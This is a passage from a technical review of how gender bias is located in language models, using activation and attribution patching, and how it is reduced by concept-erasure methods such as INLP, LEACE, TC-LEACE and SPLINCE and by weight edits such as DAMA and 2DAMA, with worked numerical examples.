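| Prakash and Lee | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Activations to those of an occupation with the opposite stereotype | Early feed-forward layers at the occupation word, then attention across many layers |

### Why the answers differ

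The clearest disagreement between studies is over whether the middle or late heads in GPT-2 small carry the effect. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the test sentences do. The nurse and farmer sentence already contains the pronoun, and the model has to decide whom it refers to. In "The nurse said that ___", the model has to choose the pronoun, so the heads must move gender information to the last word. Also, one study changed attention weights, while the other changed head outputs.

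The choice of altered prompt affects what a search can find. Replacing "nurse" with "man" swaps a stereotyped cue for factual gender, so the search finds components that carry gender from either source, which are not necessarily specific to stereotypes. Replacing "nurse" with "wrestler" compares two stereotyped cues and is better suited to studying stereotyping, although the two jobs differ in much besides gender. Adding noise to the word instead of replacing it also removes information unrelated to gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that weak noise left some of the stereotype in place, and they warn that strong noise could hide the fact that the word refers to a person.

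Restoring a component in a noisy run is also a different test from replacing one in a normal run. Suppose five heads each carry a full copy of the gender signal. Restoring any one of them brings the signal back, so all five seem important. But none may seem important when they are replaced one at a time, because the other four still carry the original signal.

Cai and colleagues measure the size of the gap between "he" and "she", regardless of which pronoun leads, so they can miss an effect entirely. Suppose "he" leads by 10 points in the noisy run, and restoring a component at "nurse" puts "she" ahead by 10 points. The component has moved the prediction by 20 points, but its measured effect is zero.

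The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement about the later feed-forward layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that these layers mattered at the last word. When Prakash and Lee replaced the feed-forward outputs at the last word from layer 21 onwards, the order of the pronouns changed in at most 7% of sentences. But by layers 20 to 22, the vectors inside their models already favoured the stereotyped pronoun in more than 70% of sentences. Later layers could widen that lead without changing which pronoun was ahead, and a test that counts only reversals would miss this. The two studies also used different models, so the measure may not be the whole explanation.

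### Estimating effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt. This is practical for 144 heads, but much less practical for the connections between components, called edges. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 32,491 candidate edges in GPT-2 small and 542,257 in Llama 2 7B.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $a$ be a component's value in the original run, $a'$ its value in the altered run, and $L$ the measure of bias. The estimate is

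$$IE \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial L / \partial a$ is the rate at which $L$ changes as $a$ begins to move. Multiplying it by the difference $a' - a$ gives an estimate of the change in $L$, assuming the rate stays constant. Two ordinary runs of the model provide the values, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component. For an edge, the difference in values comes from the component that sends the signal, and the gradient comes from the component that receives it.

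The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the original run and the altered run. Suppose $L = a^2$, where $a$ is 0 in the original run and 1 in the altered run. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$IE = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\Big|_{a + t(a' - a)}\, dt$$

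In the example, the gradients at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Their average is 1, which gives the correct answer. Doing this separately for every component would be as slow as patching. A faster version moves the whole input from one prompt to the other in small steps and averages each component's gradient over those steps, but this is also an approximation.

Because these scores are estimates, it is safest to use them to find candidates and then check those with real patching. Prakash and Lee ranked attention heads by attribution score and patched up to 100 of the highest, but the pronouns did not reverse in any of the three models. Most heads within a layer had similar scores, which suggested that many heads share the copying. When they patched every head in the layers identified by the ranking (an average of 15 layers in Llama 3 8B), the pronouns reversed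 in 80% of sentences.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used gradient estimates to rank edges in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2. One of their sentences was about a doctor who makes a mistake, and the altered version replaced "doctor" with "broadcaster", the job for which the models' predictions were most neutral. The highest-ranked edges for gender were largely the same when the sentence described a miracle instead of a mistake, but barely overlapped with those for nationality bias.

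Chandna and colleagues conclude that a few edges encode these biases. That seems too strong, because they had to disrupt about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large, to reduce their bias measure by 90%. They also rank edges using only the probability of male words, so an edge that raises the probability of male and female words equally would score as biased.

### How models keep to a stated pronoun

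The searches above use sentences that don't state the person's gender. In June 2026, Trinley and colleagues studied passages about a technician and a customer in which three influences compete: the stated pronoun, the stereotype of the occupation and the most recent pronoun.

The paper's main method patches part of an activation vector instead of a whole component. It learns a rotation of the vector that gathers one kind of information, such as the stated pronoun, into a block of coordinates. To test the block, the method copies it from a passage where the technician is "she" into one where the technician is "they". If the model then answers "she", the block carries the stated pronoun. The blocks for all three influences passed tests like this in all six models, though with varying success. The block for the most recent pronoun was distinct from the other two, which overlapped.

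Trinley and colleagues then combined the three influences in a simple formula and compared its predicted pronoun probabilities with those of ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The similarity was 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical distributions. A formula that used only the most recent pronoun scored almost as high, at 0.856 to 0.985, and leaving out the stated pronoun hardly lowered the score and sometimes raised it. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that models choose the pronoun by looking up the information given about the technician.

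They also searched for the attention heads that carry information about the pronoun to the blank. In the smallest OLMo model, with 1 billion parameters, setting 11 heads to zero cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing 29 heads cut accuracy from 88% to 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones, so many heads in that model may carry the same information.

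Other heads copy the most recent pronoun, regardless of whom it refers to. When Trinley and colleagues removed one of these heads from Qwen, accuracy on a test set rose from 46% to 90%. Each test used only 50 passages, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. The result suggests that the model already had the correct pronoun available and that the copying head overrode it.

Trinley and colleagues propose that stereotypes depend on the same heads as stated pronouns, since both link a pronoun to an occupation. If so, removing those heads to reduce stereotyping would also remove the model's ability to link the technician to the stated pronoun "they". They identified the heads with passages that state a pronoun and did not test whether the same heads carry the stereotype, so their evidence is indirect and rests on the overlap between the two blocks.

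### Shared, duplicated and shifting components

A component that carries the effect of gender may also serve other functions. Chandna and colleagues disrupted the top-ranked edges for gender and then tested how well the models judged whether sentences were grammatical. In Llama 2, the bias measure fell by 25% to 29% and the grammar score by 6% to 7%. In GPT-2 Large, the bias measure fell by only 1% to 3%, while the grammar score fell by 6% to 10%.

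Disrupting any part of a model can make it worse, so such damage does not necessarily mean that bias and grammar share the same edges. Prama and colleagues compared the edges they found with random ones in their study of a different bias, which favours "us" over "them". In Llama 3 8B, disrupting the top 1% of edges reduced the bias score by 36%, compared with 10% for the same number of random edges. The search had therefore found edges that mattered more than most for the bias, but both disruptions also lowered the model's performance on general language tests.

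Conversely, removing a component may change little because others carry the same signal. In Prakash and Lee's experiments, 100 heads were too few to reverse the pronouns, but whole layers were enough. Trinley and colleagues cite work by Xi Chen and others (2026) suggesting that large models often implement one task in several distinct circuits. If a search finds only one of these circuits, removing it could leave the stereotype in place. A large indirect effect shows that a component can change the pronoun, but testing whether the component is necessary requires removing it.

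Finding a component also doesn't guarantee that it is the best place to edit. Researchers had used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts and had successfully edited the model there, but Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Chintam and colleagues, found that the tracing results did not predict which edits would succeed.

The location can also change when developers train a model further, though the best evidence for this comes from other biases. Chandna and colleagues found that the top edges for nationality bias changed after they trained the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to nationality. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for "us versus them" bias before and after further training. In GPT-2 small, 88% to 98% of them stayed in the top 300. In Llama 2 7B, only 2% of the edges for positive statements about "us" stayed there after training on Shakespeare.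 In Llama 3 8B, none stayed after training meant to reduce the bias.

An edge can leave the top 300 after a small change in its score, so these figures may exaggerate how much the computation changed. It is unclear how far the components located for gender shift under further training, so a developer who trains the model after locating them would have to repeat the search before relying on the results.

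## Erasing gender from the model's representations

Researchers who don't know which heads or neurons carry gender can still try to delete it from the activations as a whole. This method, called concept erasure, aims to remove bias in the strongest sense, so that no probe can tell from the edited activations whether a text is about a woman or a man. If the activations no longer contain this information, later layers can't use it. But a model without any gender information would also have no basis for writing "he" after "the king", so erasure suits a program that ranks CVs better than one that writes about people.

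### Subtracting one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues made an early edit of this kind in 2016, on word embeddings. They took the differences between the vectors of ten gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", and found the direction $b$ along which these differences varied most. With $b$ scaled to length one, they changed the vector $w$ of every word that should be neutral to

$$w' = w - (w \cdot b)\,b$$

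The edit also made each neutral word equally close to both members of each gendered pair, so "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the stereotypes survived the edit. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the edited vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 strongly leaning words. It predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the edit.

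Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the edit mostly hides the bias, because it changes how each word relates to $b$ but barely changes the distance between two neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV-screening program trained on biased past decisions could learn to mark down CVs that contain these words, and so disadvantage women without using any explicitly gendered word.

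That conclusion holds for any program that learns from the whole vector, but some of the clustering would remain in any useful embedding. "Sew" and "diets" leaned female in the original vectors, while "teammates" and "knee surgery" leaned male. These words also differ in subject, so an edit that made them indistinguishable would destroy their meaning.

### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

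Perhaps gender simply occupies more than one direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let the data decide what to delete. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, is the repeated probing and deleting that Elazar and colleagues used in their grammar experiments. If $w_i$ is the weight vector of the linear classifier that learns to predict gender in round $i$, scaled to length one, that round replaces every vector $x$ with

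$$x - (w_i \cdot x)\,w_i$$

The rounds stop at linear guardedness, the state in which no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on GloVe word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, as they had expected, because the method only guards against linear classifiers. The feed-forward layers of language models are also nonlinear, so they might recover gender information that a linear classifier can't.

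The 35 rounds also delete more than necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted a single direction, the difference between the average female and average male vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and disturbed the neighbours of unrelated words less. INLP did better on a test of how strongly groups of words, such as names and careers, are associated. But most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

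### LEACE and its guarantee

A theorem explains why one direction can be enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that activations $X$ linearly guard gender $Z$ exactly when women and men have the same average activation:

$$E[X \mid Z = \text{female}] = E[X \mid Z = \text{male}] \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \text{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

The proof relies on the fact that linear probes are usually trained to minimise a convex loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. With a convex loss, predictions that vary around an average have a mean loss at least as high as the loss of the average prediction. A linear probe can therefore do no better than if every woman had the average woman's activations and every man the average man's. If those two averages are identical, the probe can predict gender no better than if it ignored the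 activations.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations the least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X])$$

The matrix $W$ "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. $P$ then picks out the part that correlates with gender, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. With two genders, this is equivalent to making the best linear guess of gender from the activations, then subtracting from each coordinate the part that the guess predicts.

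INLP removes the same direction that its classifier uses to predict gender. LEACE can measure gender along one direction and subtract along another, which makes it an oblique projection. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest place in the remaining space. But linear guardedness only determines which direction must be removed, so LEACE can also vary the remaining space to make a smaller change.

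Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They erased gender from the vector that BERT's last layer produces for each biography, then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured the gender gap within each profession, such as how much more often the classifier was correct for female nurses than for male ones. The typical size of this gap (its root mean square over the professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

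The improvement depended on not refitting the classifier. When Belrose and colleagues refitted it to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, about four fifths of its original size. No linear classifier could recover gender from the vectors across the whole dataset, yet the refitted linear classifier still treated women and men in the same profession differently.

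### Setting a component to a fixed value

A simpler edit is the steering method of Cyberey and colleagues with the gender signal held at one value, $c$, for every text. If $\hat d$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d + c\,\hat d$$

Karvonen and Marks apply an edit of this kind to hiring decisions. The edit guarantees linear guardedness when $\hat d$ is the difference between the female and male averages, because the averages differ only along that direction. It does not guarantee this when $\hat d$ comes from another source, such as ten pairs of words.

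The value $c$ is the same for every text, so a probe can't use it to detect gender, but the choice of $c$ can greatly affect the rest of the model. Suppose texts about women average 9 along the direction and texts about men average 11. Setting every text to 10 keeps the activations in their normal range. Plain subtraction sets every text to 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. LEACE avoids this by subtracting only deviations from the overall average.

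The design of the edit can greatly affect how much it harms a model's predictions, as an experiment on grammar shows. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the original LLaMA models. They worked from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method that neither corrects for the average nor adjusts for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods made parts of speech linearly unreadable, so much of the older method's extra damage probably had nothing to do with grammar.

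### Zero correlation and zero effect

An invented model with two internal numbers shows why a gender gap can survive perfect linear erasure. The first number, $p$, is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The second, $g$, is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Nurses and professors are equally common, as are women and men, but $p$ and $g$ have a correlation of 0.6, so 80% of nurses are women and 80% of professors are men.

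The best linear guess of gender is $g$ itself, and the prediction of $p$ from $g$ is $0.6g$. LEACE subtracts both predictions, so $(p, g)$ becomes $(p - 0.6g,\ 0)$. The table compares this with dropping only $g$.

| Person | Share of people | $p$ | $g$ | After LEACE | After dropping $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | −1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Female professor | 10% | −1 | 1 | −1.6 | −1 |
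| Male professor | 40% | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −1 |

After LEACE, women average 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and men average 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0. The values no longer correlate with gender, so a linear probe trained in the usual way finds nothing. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the value, which is 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses. A nonlinear probe could identify everyone's gender without knowing their profession, because all four values are different. Even a single cutoff does better than guessing, since calling everyone above 1 a man and everyone else a woman is right 60% of the time. The theorem allows this because it concerns a probe's average loss, not its accuracy at every cutoff.

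If the model uses the first number to score applicants for a nursing job, LEACE creates a direct effect of gender that did not exist before. Male and female nurses both scored 1 before the edit. After it, changing a nurse from male to female while keeping the profession fixed lowers the score from 1.6 to 0.4. A test that swapped the names on CVs would detect this effect.

Dropping $g$ alone does the opposite, removing gender's causal effect but leaving the correlation. The score then depends only on profession, so changing someone's gender while holding their profession fixed does not change it. But the remaining number still averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men, and a probe that guessed "woman" for every nurse would be right 80% of the time. In this example, no linear edit removes both the correlation and the causal effect without also deleting the profession.

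INLP would delete everything here. Its first classifier would rely on $g$, which identifies gender perfectly. With $g$ gone, $p$ still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the next round would delete that too.

The right goal depends on whether the effect of gender through profession is acceptable, a question Kilbertus and colleagues answer with resolving variables. If the employer may consider profession, only the direct effect is unwanted, and dropping $g$ is the right edit. If the effect through profession is also unfair, and the whole correlation between gender and profession arises because gender pushes people into different jobs, LEACE can help. Being female would then raise the score by 1.2 on average through profession and lower it by 1.2 directly, for a total effect of zero. The two effects cancel only on average, and every female nurse would still score below every male nurse.

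The fixed-value edit can achieve either goal, depending on the texts used to compute its direction. In texts where 80% of nurses are women, the difference between the female and male averages points along $(0.6, 1)$, which mixes profession with gender. Holding the component along this direction fixed leaves only $p - 0.6g$, up to scale, which is also what LEACE leaves. In texts with equal numbers of women and men in each job, the difference points along $(0, 1)$, and the edit removes only $g$. A researcher who wants to cut the direct effect therefore needs balanced texts.

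### A conflict that no eraser can avoid

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be unreadable across a dataset but still readable among nurses. They adjusted INLP to train each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues proved that when profession and gender are correlated, no edit can guard gender both across everyone and within each profession while keeping a linear signal of profession.

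The proof splits the covariance between the activations $E$ and gender $Z$ into three parts. Let $q$ be the share of nurses, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of women among nurses and professors, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average activations of the two professions, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances between activations and gender within each profession. Then

$$\text{Cov}(E, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

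Guarding gender across everyone makes the left side zero, and guarding it within each profession makes $c_0$ and $c_1$ zero. If both are done, the last term must also be zero. Since women are more common among nurses than among professors, this is only possible if $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, and then a linear probe can't separate nurses from professors. In the two-number example, with gender coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, the last term is 0.192 after LEACE, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both −0.192, which cancels it.

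He and colleagues proved a matching result for complete statistical independence, so the same conflict arises with stronger erasers. If no probe of any kind can read gender from the activations, but the activations still distinguish nurses from professors, then gender must be readable within at least one of the two professions.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE (the letters stand for "task-conditional"), gives up on guarding gender across everyone. It applies the LEACE formula to $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the overall covariance:

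$$r_{TC}(E) = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(E - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ whitens them, and $P_C$ projects onto the whitened versions of $c_0$ and $c_1$. The edit removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires gender and profession labels, but applying it to a new text does not. In the two-number example, TC-LEACE turns $(p, g)$ into $(p,\ 0.6p)$, which keeps the profession and replaces the person's actual gender with the best guess from profession.

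He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on image embeddings, not text. Their main dataset contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly correlated with a collapsed lung and reveals that the patient has had treatment. The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

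| Probe | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for the collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear, for the collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear or nonlinear, for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Within each diagnosis, TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, with only about a quarter as much damage to linear diagnosis. The distortion from the nurse example also appeared in this real data. Before the edit, the linear probe was better at recognising a collapsed lung in patients with a tube than in patients without one, and after LEACE it was worse. Neither eraser came close to hiding the tube, since the score of 0.77 for detecting it is still far above guessing.

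The second dataset contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The experiment used 85 pairs of attributes from it, most of them weakly correlated. TC-LEACE reduced the damage to linear probes mainly for the strongly correlated pairs, and its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The theorem applies to any vectors, including a language model's activations. It is not known how much TC-LEACE would help with gender and profession in text, though the two are strongly correlated for jobs such as nursing.

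### Keeping the task signal with SPLINCE

SPLINCE is another compromise. It keeps gender linearly unreadable across everyone, as LEACE does, and also protects information about a chosen task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, looked for the smallest edit $P$ that meets two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{x,z} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y}$$

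Here $\Sigma_{x,z}$ is the covariance between the activations and gender, and $\Sigma_{x,y}$ is their covariance with the task, such as profession. The first condition alone gives LEACE. With both, the solution is

$$P = W^{+} V\,(U^{T} V)^{-1} U^{T}\, W$$

where $W$ is again the whitening matrix. The columns of $U$ span the directions that don't correlate with gender after whitening. The columns of $V$ span the space where the edited activations will lie, which has to include the directions that carry the task. A solution exists only if the task and gender covariances don't point in the same direction.

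In the two-number example, LEACE reduces the covariance between the first number and profession from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE restores it to 1 by dividing $p - 0.6g$ by 0.64. Nurses again average 1 and professors −1. But female nurses are now at 0.625 and male nurses at 2.5, so the direct effect of gender has grown from 1.2 to 1.875. SPLINCE has more options in a model with thousands of dimensions, but by the theorem of He and colleagues it still has to leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession.

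SPLINCE also has no advantage over LEACE when someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues proved that the two methods then lead to exactly the same predictions, because both delete the same direction and the new classifier can undo any difference in how they arrange the rest. In the X-ray tests, the two methods' results for retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009.

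SPLINCE is more useful when the later layers stay unchanged, as they normally do in a language model. Holstege and colleagues report that in this setting it removed stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information about gender. This is more suitable than full erasure for a model that should treat kings as male without assuming that nurses are female. Limisiewicz and colleagues apply projections to a model's weights instead of its activations.

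### Erasing gender from nonlinear probes

None of these edits stops a nonlinear probe from reading gender, and Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists. In the worst case, activations could hold gender in encrypted form, and finding it to delete it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Real activations are unlikely to be so extreme, and several methods try to remove the nonlinear traces that do occur.

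One approach is to make the entire distribution of activations the same for women and men, instead of only the average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn an orthogonal projection that brings the two distributions as close together as possible. They measure the distance between the distributions as

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2\,E[k(x, y)]$$

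where $x$ and $x'$ are the projected activations of two random women, $y$ and $y'$ those of two random men, and $k$ measures the similarity of two vectors. If women resemble other women more than they resemble men, the first two terms outweigh the last. With the similarity function they use, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of gender and more of everything else. Because this training doesn't guarantee equal averages, one version of the method applies a form of LEACE first.

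Obliviator uses a trained neural network instead of a projection. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train the network to minimise HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the new activations and gender, while preserving dependence on the original activations and, if labels are available, on the profession. It works in many small steps because trying to meet both goals in one step tends to produce a poor compromise.

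With the best earlier methods that Akbari and colleagues tested on the BERT biographies, nonlinear probes still predicted gender 8 to 14 percentage points better than guessing. Obliviator brought them close to guessing. The loss in profession accuracy was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, but it was mild for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters when the training used profession labels. The biographies were the same each time, so part of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession.

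In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler training goal. An encoder $e$ turns the activation $x$ into a code, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from the code plus the person's gender $c$. Training minimises

$$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x), c)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$, averaged over the data, and the second penalises any dependence between the code and gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't have to contain it. If the decoder can rebuild $x$ perfectly and the code is independent of gender, the code must hold everything in the activation except gender.

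With BERT, probes predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Profession accuracy fell from about 80% to about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% when it didn't use profession labels and 61% when it did. With a small Llama 3.2 model, profession accuracy stayed at about 81%, but probes still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

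The method's theory assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the activation, but in biographies gender is correlated with profession. Simai and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data by making one of three hidden quantities increasingly dependent on the concept they were erasing. The concept stayed unreadable throughout, but the code lost more and more information about the dependent quantity while keeping information about the other two. In biographies, the dependent quantity would be profession, so some loss of accuracy is expected.

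Simai and colleagues used the decoder to steer Llama 2, a text-generating model, in its version with 7 billion parameters. They gave the decoder the opposite gender and replaced the model's final activation with the result. New probes could then recover the person's original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%. Profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. Three simpler steering methods made the original gender easier to recover than before steering, with accuracy of 89% to 99%, probably because they shift all the activations for one gender in a similar way.

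Repeating the replacement for every new word made the text much worse. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97 as small decoding errors accumulated. Simai and colleagues fixed this by keeping the original activation and adding only the difference between the two decoded versions. Perplexity dropped to 2.46, and profession accuracy returned to 56.1%. But this version no longer erases anything, because it leaves the original activation in place and steers the model towards a gender.

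## Changing weights so that stereotyped cues stop producing gendered outputs

Several methods change the model's weights, the parameters that multiply the activations in each layer, to stop "nurse" from leading to "she" while "king" still leads to "he". This is a narrower goal than erasing gender altogether, because the model keeps its gender representation.

### A feed-forward layer as a lookup table

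A feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$. Researchers call the input to the second matrix the key $u$ and its output the value $v$, so that $v = Wu$. As Cai and colleagues explain, such a matrix can work as a lookup table. If the keys $k_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, the matrix

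$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

returns exactly $v_i$ for the key $k_i$. Real keys overlap, so the lookup is approximate. A stereotype is then an entry in the table, where the key for "The nurse laughed because" retrieves a value that makes "she" more probable.

To find these entries, Limisiewicz and colleagues run sentences about occupations through the model and record the key at the last word. They then search for the values that would produce each pronoun. For "he", "she" and "they" in turn, they adjust a vector $z$ in 20 small steps to minimise

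$$L(z, o) = -\log P(o \mid X, z) + \lambda_1 D_{KL} + \lambda_2 \|z\|^2$$

The first term is small when the model, with $z$ in place of the layer's output, gives the pronoun $o$ a high probability after the prompt $X$. The second penalises changes to the model's predictions on neutral prompts, and the third keeps $z$ short.

### DAMA: projecting gendered values out of the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues introduced DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation) in 2023. It uses a statistical method called partial least squares to find the directions in the layer's output that best predict the pronoun values. The user sets the number of directions in advance. For LLaMA 7B, whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers, it was 256. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $B$, DAMA replaces $W$ with

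$$\hat W = \left(I - B(B^T B)^{-1} B^T\right) W$$

$\hat W$ provably maps keys to values with the smallest squared error among all matrices whose outputs for the stereotyped keys have no component along those directions. The proof assumes that the original $W$ had the smallest squared error of any matrix, which is plausible after training but only approximately true.

The projection doesn't depend on the key, so it removes the same directions from the layer's output for every input. Suppose the layer returns $(3, -2)$ at the end of the nurse sentence and $(1, 4)$ at the end of the king sentence, where a positive second number favours "he" and a negative one favours "she". After the edit it returns $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so its output no longer favours either pronoun in either sentence. DAMA weakens the arrow from the gender representation to the pronoun, although the goal was to cut the arrow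 from "nurse" to that representation.

The results for LLaMA 7B match this account. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited eight upper layers and tested the model on professions left out of the editing data. In their regression, the stereotype coefficient $a_s$ fell from 0.235 to −0.005, and the factual coefficient $a_f$ from 0.320 to 0.038. For a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype rating, the predicted lead of "he" shrank from 39 percentage points to 3.

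DAMA reduced bias on broader tests much less than it reduced $a_s$. In WinoBias, the model must decide which of two occupations in a sentence a pronoun refers to. LLaMA 7B had been 40.3 points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype, and DAMA reduced this gap to 31.5. On StereoSet, the share of cases where the model preferred the stereotyped completion fell only from 71.9% to 69.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. In the largest model, LLaMA 65B, the edit had a weaker effect and did more damage. It reduced $a_s$ only from 0.249 to 0.185 and lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 73.9% to 67.7%.

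### 2DAMA: separating two signals

2DAMA (2025) is meant to separate the directions that carry stereotypes from those that carry factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues placed 219 occupations and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" in the same eleven templates. They also replaced partial least squares with LEACE, an erasure method that determines the number of directions from the data.

Let $X$ be the layer's output, $Z_b$ the stereotype signal and $Z_f$ the factual one. The paper's theorem concerns the smallest edit $P$ that makes $\text{Cov}(PX, Z_b)$ zero. It states that this edit leaves factual gender untouched:

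$$\text{Cov}(PX, Z_f) = \text{Cov}(X, Z_f)$$

The theorem assumes that the signals are independent of each other once $X$ is known, and that $X$ correlates with them along orthogonal directions.

The proof uses only the second assumption, which is not quite enough because LEACE whitens the activations first. The stereotype and factual gender directions have to be at right angles after whitening, as Holstege and colleagues correctly state when they compare their own eraser, SPLINCE, with LEACE. For example, suppose $X$ consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the stereotype has covariance $(1, 0)$ with them and factual gender has covariance $(0, 1)$, the directions are at right angles before whitening, but LEACE still changes the factual covariance to $(0.5, 1)$.

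Real models are unlikely to meet either version. Limisiewicz and colleagues expect the two signals to be correlated, because training text often doesn't clearly separate factual from stereotyped gender. They therefore give up the guarantee and use a threshold, $t$. 2DAMA splits the covariance into separate dimensions, measures how much of the stereotype signal, $s_i$, and of the factual signal, $f_i$, each one carries, and uses $t$ to decide which dimensions to keep.

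The paper describes this rule in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the edit deletes dimensions that correlate $t$ times more strongly with factual gender than with the stereotype, which would delete what the method is supposed to protect. According to a figure caption, a dimension survives if its stereotype covariance is below the threshold. Since $t$ is a ratio of bias to factual signal, the caption's rule amounts to

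$$\text{keep dimension } i \text{ if } s_i < t f_i$$

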